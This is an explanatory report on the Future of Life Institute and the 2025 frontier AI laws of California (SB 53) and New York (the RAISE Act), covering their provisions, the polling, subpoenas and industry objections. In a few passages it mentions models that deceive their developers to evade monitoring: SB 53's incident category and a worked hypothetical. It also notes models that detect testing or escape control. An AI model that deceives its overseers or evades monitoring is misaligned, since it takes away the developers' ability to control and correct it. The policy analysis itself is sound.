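# The Future of Life Institute and the 2025 Frontier AI Laws of California and New York

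## From the veto of SB 1047 to two state laws

In 2025 California and New York became the first US states to pass laws on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both states define frontier models mainly by the computing power used to train them. In their final form, both are transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, but let them choose their own technical standards.

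The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks, backed both the California and New York laws. It calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, with more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe. Its involvement in these laws goes back to SB 1047, a stricter California bill that was vetoed the year before.

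### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, took SB 1047 through the California legislature in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million. If another company spent $10 million or more building on one of these models, the bill covered the resulting model too, as Engadget reported in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

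SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut a model down before they began training it. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to an outside audit. They could not lawfully have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen all this. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the later bill, lists these provisions. The state attorney general could also have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

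Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted while Congress did nothing. But he objected to the bill's design. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and so applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

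The first two objections are in tension. The first was that SB 1047 covered too few models, and the second was that it was too strict on harmless uses of the models it did cover. To meet both, Wiener would have had to write a different kind of law, one that regulated models according to their use.

FLI had campaigned for SB 1047. It sent its newsletter readers a call to action, made two videos about support for the bill and published an explainer, and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote an op-ed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Aguirre had also defended the bill's computing threshold, which Newsom attacked. He told the Associated Press that counting computing operations was one of the best thresholds available for now, according to FLI's *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*.

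The day after the veto, Aguirre (2024) called the decision "incredibly disappointing" in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* and blamed furious lobbying by companies that wished to be accountable to no one. He asked for legislation at the state, federal and global levels. He also argued that the bill had simply aimed to hold the largest companies to safety testing they had already promised. That is a fair account of the testing duties, but the bill's shutdown requirement, legal bar on release and new state board went beyond holding companies to a promise to test.

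### The expert working group

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would turn to outside experts. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had vocally opposed SB 1047, as Fortune (2024) noted. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June.

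*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular bill. Its motto is "trust but verify", meaning that policy should let developers use what they know about their own systems and give outsiders the means to check their claims. The group was more concerned about the evidence than the veto might have suggested. They wrote that signs that models could help novices work towards biological and chemical weapons had grown between the draft and the final version, and that new research suggested models could often detect when someone was testing them.

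Four recommendations matter for what followed.

- **Publication.** Developers should disclose how they handle safety. A 2024 index of 14 major developers had given them an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.
- **Whistleblowers.** Protection should perhaps extend beyond reports of lawbreaking, because a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any statute.
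- **Incident reporting.** The state should start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, make reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and widen the list as it learns.
- **Outside assessment.** Independent evaluators should test models, with legal protection for researchers who do so in good faith.

The group gave Newsom only partial support on thresholds, the main subject of his veto message. It called every threshold an imperfect proxy and advised lawmakers to pick one that suited the rule's purpose and to keep it easy to change. It also reported that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model had shown, which supports his worry about small models.

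### SB 53 as signed

Wiener based his second bill on the report. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that help to draft it and lead the campaign for it. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, lists this bill's sponsors as Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. FLI supported the bill but was not a sponsor. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

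The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, but the main ones fall on large developers. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year.

Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 applies equally to this scheme. The computing threshold is identical, the revenue test shrinks the group further, and the duties are the same whether a hospital or a homework app uses the model. The duties, however, were lighter than those in SB 1047. Legislators conceded in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need another law. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to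 the definitions each year, but it cannot make the changes itself. The July draft would have let the attorney general redefine a large developer by regulation.

Here, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

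Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability levels at which the company considers a model dangerous, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company before anyone outside has access. No provision sets a standard for how safe a model must be, so a company could probably comply with a framework that covered every topic superficially.

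The stronger obligation is that a large developer must follow its published framework or risk a penalty. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, which is close to what Aguirre had asked for after the veto. It also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. That is harder to do unnoticed because the framework is public, and a company that materially changes it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

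When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, by default every three months.

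**Incident reports.** Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
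- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the last type of incident requires no actual harm. Wiener's office called it a world first. Members of the public may also file reports, as the working group had suggested. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027.

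**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or the appropriate people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But covered employees include only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

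A 14-member consortium is to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would widen access to computing power for research. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but the provision depends on the legislature funding it.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. This penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under the penalty section for failing to. SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm caused by an AI system, one of its sharpest differences from SB 1047.

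The working group's fourth recommendation, outside assessment, nearly made it into the law. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out amendments that would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors every year to check that they were following their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The Assembly rewrote the bill on 5 September, and the final text has no audit requirement. A large developer only has to describe how it uses third parties and how far they were involved, and it appears that it can lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

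The deletion is visible in the legislature's findings in SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The findings repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations.

### The RAISE Act, in June and in its final form

In June 2025, three months before California acted on SB 53, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, introduced by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was much closer to SB 1047 than to a pure transparency law. It required large developers to publish a safety framework (called a "safety and security protocol"), put appropriate safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.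 Most importantly, it barred them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's counterpart to catastrophic risk.

That bar would also have applied to a dangerous model that a company kept in-house, because the June definition of "deploy" included the developer's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance. The bill contained no test for what counted as "unreasonable", so a court would have had to supply one, perhaps after the fact. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of such a rule is over whether this is a flaw or how negligence law usually works.

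Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature would pass a second bill changing its terms, which New York calls a chapter amendment. In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to replace the bill's entire text with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, before she and Bores agreed on a mixture of the two.

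The resulting bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed the June text and replaced it. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. Most of its definitions and duties follow SB 53 nearly word for word.

| | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost, or a distilled copy costing over $5 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
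| Large developer | Over $500 million annual revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million annual revenue |
| Threshold of harm | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
| Bar on unreasonably risky release | No | Yes | No |
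| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Office that receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 90th day after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

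The change in coverage matters more than it looks. Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can cheaply copy much of the larger model's ability. The June text covered such copies, but the final text covers them only if the copy itself passes 10²⁶ operations. A company's spending can also far exceed its revenue. A start-up that had raised a billion dollars and spent most of it on training, with no product yet on sale, would have been a large developer under the June text but has only the lighter duties under the final one.

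New York kept some provisions that California lacks. The 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its significant owners, and it faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file. It must also pay a share of the new office's running costs. The office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting requirements. But the New York law has no whistleblower provisions. It also does not require audits, although Bommasani and colleagues had described the pending proposal as including audits.

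Gounardes has since tried to restore some of what the amendments removed. His May 2026 bill would have the new office set minimum standards for safety frameworks, according to LegiList's *S 10456*, which lists the bill as in committee.

### One incident under three texts

Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue has spent well over $100 million on training and operates a frontier model in both states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, its engineers establish that the model has been deceiving them to evade their monitoring. The deception occurred in ordinary use, outside any test, and makes a mass-casualty attack materially more likely, but nobody is in immediate danger.

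Under SB 53, the company has until Tuesday 16 February to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. If it doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

Under the final RAISE Act, the company must report to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February. Failing to report could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million if the company has violated the law before. Both states can penalise the company, so a first offence in both could cost it $2 million, a third of one per cent of its annual revenue.

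If the June text had become the lasting law, the deadline would have been the same Thursday, but the report would have gone to New York's attorney general and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

If the engineers had found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both enacted laws would have required the company to alert the police or another suitable authority by Tuesday morning. The June text set no shorter deadline for such risks.

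If the company instead discovers on that Monday that thieves have copied the model's weights, and nobody has been hurt so far, the theft is a reportable incident under the June text as long as it provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under both laws as they now stand, the theft of weights counts only once it has led to death or injury, so the company need not report it to either office.

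## What FLI argued and what it did

FLI's case for state AI laws starts from the fact that drug companies, aircraft makers and even sandwich shops have to meet safety standards. It would be strange, FLI argues, to exempt the companies that build frontier models. Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, made this point in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025), four days after Newsom signed SB 53. In a TIME op-ed, he answered the worry that rules would slow AI down by arguing that other American industries innovate under safety rules and are still the envy of the world. He wrote that an exemption for AI would therefore be "nothing less than corporate welfare". FLI excerpted the op-ed in its newsletter *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*.

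Kleinman added that voters of both parties wanted rules and that Congress had not provided them. Until it did, he argued, both red and blue states would have to make their own. This argument requires only that a state law be better than no law, not that states be especially good at regulating AI.

FLI's best evidence that companies won't do enough about safety voluntarily is its own AI Safety Index, for which a panel of outside experts graded eight AI companies. In the third edition, summarised in FLI's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored well above xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The widest gaps were in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover those subjects, so they should make the most difference to the companies that had done the least. But three of the five lower-scoring companies are Chinese,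 and a state attorney general might struggle to enforce the laws against them.

A weakness of the comparison with other industries is that it supports a much stronger law than either state passed. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator that its product is safe before selling it, whereas a developer under SB 53 writes its own standard and needs nobody's approval to release a model. Kleinman said that lawmakers had begun to establish "the same safeguards that exist for every other industry", which is true only if "begun" means a small first step.

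### What the polls can show

Kleinman said that 82% of Republicans wanted some limits on how AI may be used, and that over 70% of voters wanted the government to set safety standards. He named no pollster, and the source remains unclear. The figures can't have come from FLI's own survey that autumn, because FLI was still collecting answers when he published his statement.

Even a well-documented poll with that wording wouldn't show much about support for SB 53, because a voter who wants AI kept away from nuclear weapons but otherwise unregulated would be counted in the 82%.

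The figure that campaigners used in New York, 84% support for the RAISE Act, is easier to trace. It comes from Shelter (2025), *NEW POLL*, which reported that 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill and 8% opposed it. Shelter's firm, Beacon Research, interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May 2025. The article is marked as sponsored content but does not name the sponsor. It reads as a pitch to legislators, in which Shelter told them that 64% of voters would be more likely to back a candidate who supported the bill. Care2's petition page, *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*, repeated the 84% as support for "the bill's goals".

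Some of Shelter's numbers look odd together. Support for the bill was 84% overall, but 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. Unless Hispanic voters outnumbered white voters in the sample, support among voters outside these three groups must have been below 84%.

More importantly, Shelter described the RAISE Act as a law requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks before release and to put reasonable safeguards in place if they found any. This fairly summarized the bill that New York's legislature passed in June, but the final act does not require such safeguards. The 84% is therefore at best evidence of support for a stronger law than the one New York enacted.

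FLI reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 73% of the 2,000 adults it surveyed wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development of AI, and that about as many wanted it regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment.

Universities and research centres have found smaller majorities for regulation. In a March 2026 Vanderbilt University poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating technology companies as AI advances, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults that February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. These polls support Kleinman's claim about bipartisan demand reasonably well, although his 82% figure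 is not very informative.

The evidence that voters want *states* to regulate AI is weaker. In a May 2026 Fox News poll that Beacon Research helped conduct, 39% said state governments should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI, compared with 51% for the federal government and 54% for the tech industry.

Wording matters a great deal in polls on state AI regulation. In May 2025, 70% of voters agreed that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI, because doing so could roll back protections for children, according to *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* by Common Sense Media, which was campaigning against the ban. In an early June poll sponsored by the tech industry association TechNet, 69% agreed that a patchwork of state laws would entrench big developers and hurt small ones, according to TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document*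 (2025). Each question included a reason to say yes, and presumably many people would have agreed with both.

FLI has also told its readers that Americans reject federal preemption by three to one. That ratio appears to come from a November 2025 poll of 1,000 voters by the Institute for Family Studies. The institute, which also opposes preemption, lists the poll in *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026).

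### FLI's part in SB 53

FLI's clearest documented act before SB 53 passed was signing a letter in support of the bill. On 7 August 2025, 34 people, including Alexandra Tsalidis for FLI, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Encode AI (2025) has posted the letter, which lists the bill's three sponsors first among the signatories.

Wicks's committee deals with the cost of bills, so the signatories began with cost. They wrote that CalCompute would cost nothing unless the legislature funded it, and that penalties would more than cover the cost of any successful enforcement. They then matched the bill's main provisions to recommendations from Newsom's expert group, and argued that the bill's demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

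A law can be useful even if companies already do more than it requires, partly because a company can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. The signatories also wanted the state to gather evidence on risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control, for which the expert group had called the evidence unclear but growing. This is probably the best argument for a transparency law in particular, because lawmakers who don't yet know enough to set technical standards can still require disclosures that would help them set some later.

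Tsalidis seems to have joined a letter that others had largely written. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had quoted most of the same text in its analysis for a hearing on 16 July, crediting the Secure AI Project and a coalition of groups. The analysis did not list FLI as a registered supporter. FLI was also not among the supporters whom Encode AI (2025) quoted in a press release on 9 July, who included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Nor was it one of the 23 groups that wrote to Newsom on 24 September in a letter posted by Encode AI (2025), but most of those groups work on child safety or with young people, so its absence from that letter may mean little.

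The bill Tsalidis endorsed in August was stronger than the one Newsom signed because it still had the audit requirement and the attorney general's power to change the definition of a large developer. Kleinman did not mention the removal of either provision in his October statement. He applauded Newsom, called the law "a landmark moment" and said that "more work remains", but did not specify what work.

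### FLI's part in the RAISE Act

There is even less evidence of FLI's involvement in New York. In November 2025 Mark Brakel, its director of policy, covered the RAISE Act in his weekly video series, along with the question of an AI bubble and a research paper on rogue AI. In the newsletter that advertised the video, FLI asked readers to contact Congress about preemption, but did not ask them to write to Hochul, who was then deciding what to do with the bill. FLI does not seem to have published testimony or a memo to legislators on the RAISE Act.

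Other groups ran the visible campaign. Encode's vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, spoke in favour of the bill when it passed, as IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported. In December, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether organised a letter in which more than 150 New York parents, some of whom had lost children and blamed chatbots and social media, asked Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. The Tech Oversight Project used the headline of its *ICYMI* (2025) to call on her to sign the law, "Not Water It Down".

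Hochul insisted on a weaker text, which The Verge covered in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. FLI's December newsletter called the signing "a huge win". It listed the 72-hour reporting rule, the penalties and the new oversight office, but did not mention anything supporters had lost, including the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

FLI's publicly visible effort on the two laws that passed was much smaller than its campaign for SB 1047 the year before. State lobbying filings would show whether FLI also paid anyone to work on the bills in Sacramento or Albany, and its grant records would show whether it funded any of SB 53's sponsors. Without those records, it would be wrong to conclude either that FLI stayed out or that it was quietly behind the campaign for the bills.

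### The OpenAI subpoenas

OpenAI tried to find out more about these connections in court. Elon Musk had sued to stop the company's conversion to a for-profit business, and OpenAI used the case to subpoena documents from organisations that had criticised the conversion. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). FLI's president, Max Tegmark, received one in August 2025, and FLI received one on 2 October.

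The demands on Encode are the best documented. OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August, as Krietzberg reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, known online as thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced the nine requests. OpenAI asked for:

- any communications with Musk, FLI, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg about OpenAI or the lawsuit;
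- the name of every funder, with dates and amounts;
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or restructuring;
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

Calvin alleged that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics while the legislature was still debating SB 53. Encode had three full-time staff, and he said that Musk had never funded or spoken to the group. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog The Midas Project, told Field that every insurer he approached afterwards had turned him down, with at least one citing the dispute. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told her that the demands would be expensive to answer or fight, and that he found it "really hard" to see their relevance to the case.

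OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the subpoenas were routine. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so it was fair to ask who was paying for it. He said lawyers usually begin by requesting "all" documents and then negotiate the requests down. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to harmonise it with other standards.

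Kwon has a point about the brief, since an organisation that takes sides in a lawsuit can expect questions about its links to the parties. His defence is much weaker on SB 53. The bill had nothing to do with whether OpenAI could restructure, and Kwon wrote that the company had been asking who funded Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53. In August, after seeing how much material OpenAI was seeking, a judge said the court was reconsidering an earlier ruling that had let the company investigate Musk's takeover efforts. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great", although he also thought Musk was out to get the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

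The subpoena to FLI itself can't have affected SB 53, because Newsom had signed the bill three days earlier. Aguirre told Field that the demands on FLI and Tegmark were "quite broad", like Encode's. He didn't say whether they mentioned the bill.

### Praising a disclosure law while asking for a ban

On 22 October 2025, less than three weeks after Kleinman applauded SB 53, FLI released its Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. The signatories call for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. They include Prince Harry, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice, as Transformer reported in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence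 ban*. FLI counted more than 120,000 signatures within about a month.

In the newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, FLI praised SB 53 within a few paragraphs of this statement and hoped the rest of the country would look to California as an example.

Yet neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Under either law, a company could announce the attempt in its safety framework, describe its precautions, follow them and remain in compliance.

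The two positions are consistent if the laws are a first step. Scientists can't reach a consensus on whether superintelligence is controllable without knowing what happens inside the companies, and reports of models deceiving their developers are the sort of evidence they would need. There is also a political reason to accept the weaker laws. Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill, and a state that has passed one AI safety law has an office, a set of definitions and some legislators with a stake in improving that law.

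But if FLI is right about the danger, disclosure may achieve very little. Its Safety Index found that none of the eight companies had presented an explicit plan for controlling smarter-than-human AI. A law that makes companies publish their plans would reveal that gap without closing it. *Control Inversion*, a study Aguirre published in November 2025, argues that superintelligence would not be under meaningful human control on the current path. On that view, a company could comply fully with SB 53 and still cause the catastrophe.

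The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected to self-assessment for a reason that doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. They wrote that a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams, and that the public shouldn't expect large developers to assess themselves without independent oversight. They thought the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification", which the final law leaves optional. I expect this argument to persuade more legislators than Aguirre's.

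Voters may also prefer something between disclosure and prohibition. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Most of the survey's policy questions presented each option with the strongest objection to it. Respondents preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. Neither state's law requires any particular safeguard.

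FLI has since made demands that go well beyond either law. In September 2026 Brakel called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. In November FLI publicised a condemnation of Anthropic for racing towards it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, but do not limit how far a company may let those models improve themselves.

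## The industry case against the laws, and what it changed

Most of the industry's written case concerns the RAISE Act, which in June 2025 was the stricter of the two bills. The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source developers and researchers, wrote to New York's legislative leaders on 10 June, two days before the bill passed. A week later, Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, asked Governor Hochul to veto it on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* is a joint letter from that free-market institute, NetChoice, the tech industry group Chamber of Progress and five other organisations. The coalition seems to have been criticising an earlier draft, because it objected to fines tied to a developer's computing budget, and the bill that passed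 had fixed maximum fines.

Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors in California, published the fullest replies. FLI does not seem to have answered the letters itself.

### Five objections and the replies

All three letters objected that a developer can't know what people will do with a general-purpose model. Hedger wrote that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, or a software company when a criminal types a fraudulent letter. He also complained that terms such as "unreasonable risk" were too vague for a company to know whether it was complying.

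Encode replied that the bill covered only a few extreme harms, and that safety assessments for cars, drugs and aircraft never find every risk either. It agreed that the state should prosecute someone who builds a bioweapon with AI, but said that by then it may be too late. In response to the charge of vagueness, it pointed out that courts already apply "unreasonable risk" in many fields.

Hedger's car analogy is weaker than it looks, because carmakers are held responsible for dangerous designs. The liability was also narrower than the letters implied, since New York's attorney general could have fined a developer for violating the bill's duties, not for every harm that followed. But Encode understated the bill's requirements when it wrote that developers only had to report on how they tested for these risks, because the June text also barred unreasonably risky releases.

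The AI Alliance's main concern was open-source models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Developers cannot control how these models are used after release, so the alliance called the bill a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. Encode answered that the cybersecurity duties applied only to models within a developer's control, and that the bill had no rules on models derived from the original.

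That doesn't fully answer the objection. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer can't recall it. A model that is reasonably safe on a company's servers might therefore pose an unreasonable risk as a free download, so the bar on release would probably have restricted open models more. Supporters could defend this extra burden by replying that open release is riskier for the most dangerous models, but they would be conceding that the burden exists.

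The alliance also called computing power a "bad proxy for actual risk", citing the same efficiency gains that Newsom's expert group reported. The coalition argued that the bill would hurt start-ups without the staff to handle compliance. Encode pointed out that the bill covered only developers spending at least $100 million on computing for frontier models.

These two complaints conflict. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to cover more companies, including start-ups, but none of the letters asked for that. The revenue test that later replaced the spending test is an even worse indicator of danger.

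The coalition made a better point when it asked why, if these models are so dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, a research consortium of New York universities. Encode did not respond to this. A university consortium's models could still be dangerous, even if it has less commercial reason to rush.

On free speech, Hedger relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*. In that 2024 case, the federal appeals court for California and other western states found that making businesses give opinions on the potential harms of their websites compelled speech. He saw the same problem in making AI companies describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm. Encode had no reply to this either. One possible answer is that a safety framework mostly describes a company's own procedures, which is closer to a factual disclosure than an opinion. This defense is weaker for a summary of how likely a model is to contribute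 to a catastrophe.

The ruling does not bind federal courts in New York, so the argument threatens SB 53 more than the RAISE Act. No court appears to have ruled on the argument for either law.

Finally, opponents predicted that companies would leave. The Chamber of Progress said the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Encode replied that industry had made the same prediction about earlier New York laws, such as one on children's social media feeds, but that companies had stayed for the customers and talent.

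The coalition's complaint that the bill would reach developers anywhere in the country undermined the argument that it would drive them out of New York. If the complaint was right, a developer could not escape the bill by moving its office to New Jersey. The AI Alliance's version is more plausible. It warned that providers of free models might forbid New York companies to use them. A provider would lose little revenue by doing so, since it wasn't charging those companies.

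### Where the companies stood

The developers were less united than their trade groups. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while it was before the legislature, though it wanted more detail on testing than the bill required. It argued that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a legal duty would stop those who did so from gaining an advantage. Anthropic already published most of what the bill required, so the law would burden it less than it would a rival that published little. Yet its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the RAISE Act in June 2025, calling some of its key definitions too broad or unclear and warning of a risk to smaller companies.

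OpenAI and Meta gave SB 53 soft support but warned against a patchwork of state laws, according to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta had lobbied against SB 1047 and opposed the RAISE Act through groups including the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. xAI took no public position on SB 53.

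A company can therefore sound agreeable in public while its trade association asks for a veto. OpenAI's position is hard to determine for a similar reason. Its strategy chief said it had not opposed SB 53. That could be true even if OpenAI was among the companies whose input had weakened the bill, as Dayen, the editor of *The American Prospect*, reported.

SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047 mainly because it required less. Wiener called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law. The United States Studies Centre also counted only three models that met SB 53's thresholds at the time.

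The politics had changed too. Pho (2026) recalled in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress had intervened against SB 1047 in 2024 and called its concerns "hypothetical". In 2025 Wiener could point to recommendations from experts Newsom had chosen. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that in other states too, the strictest bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

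### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

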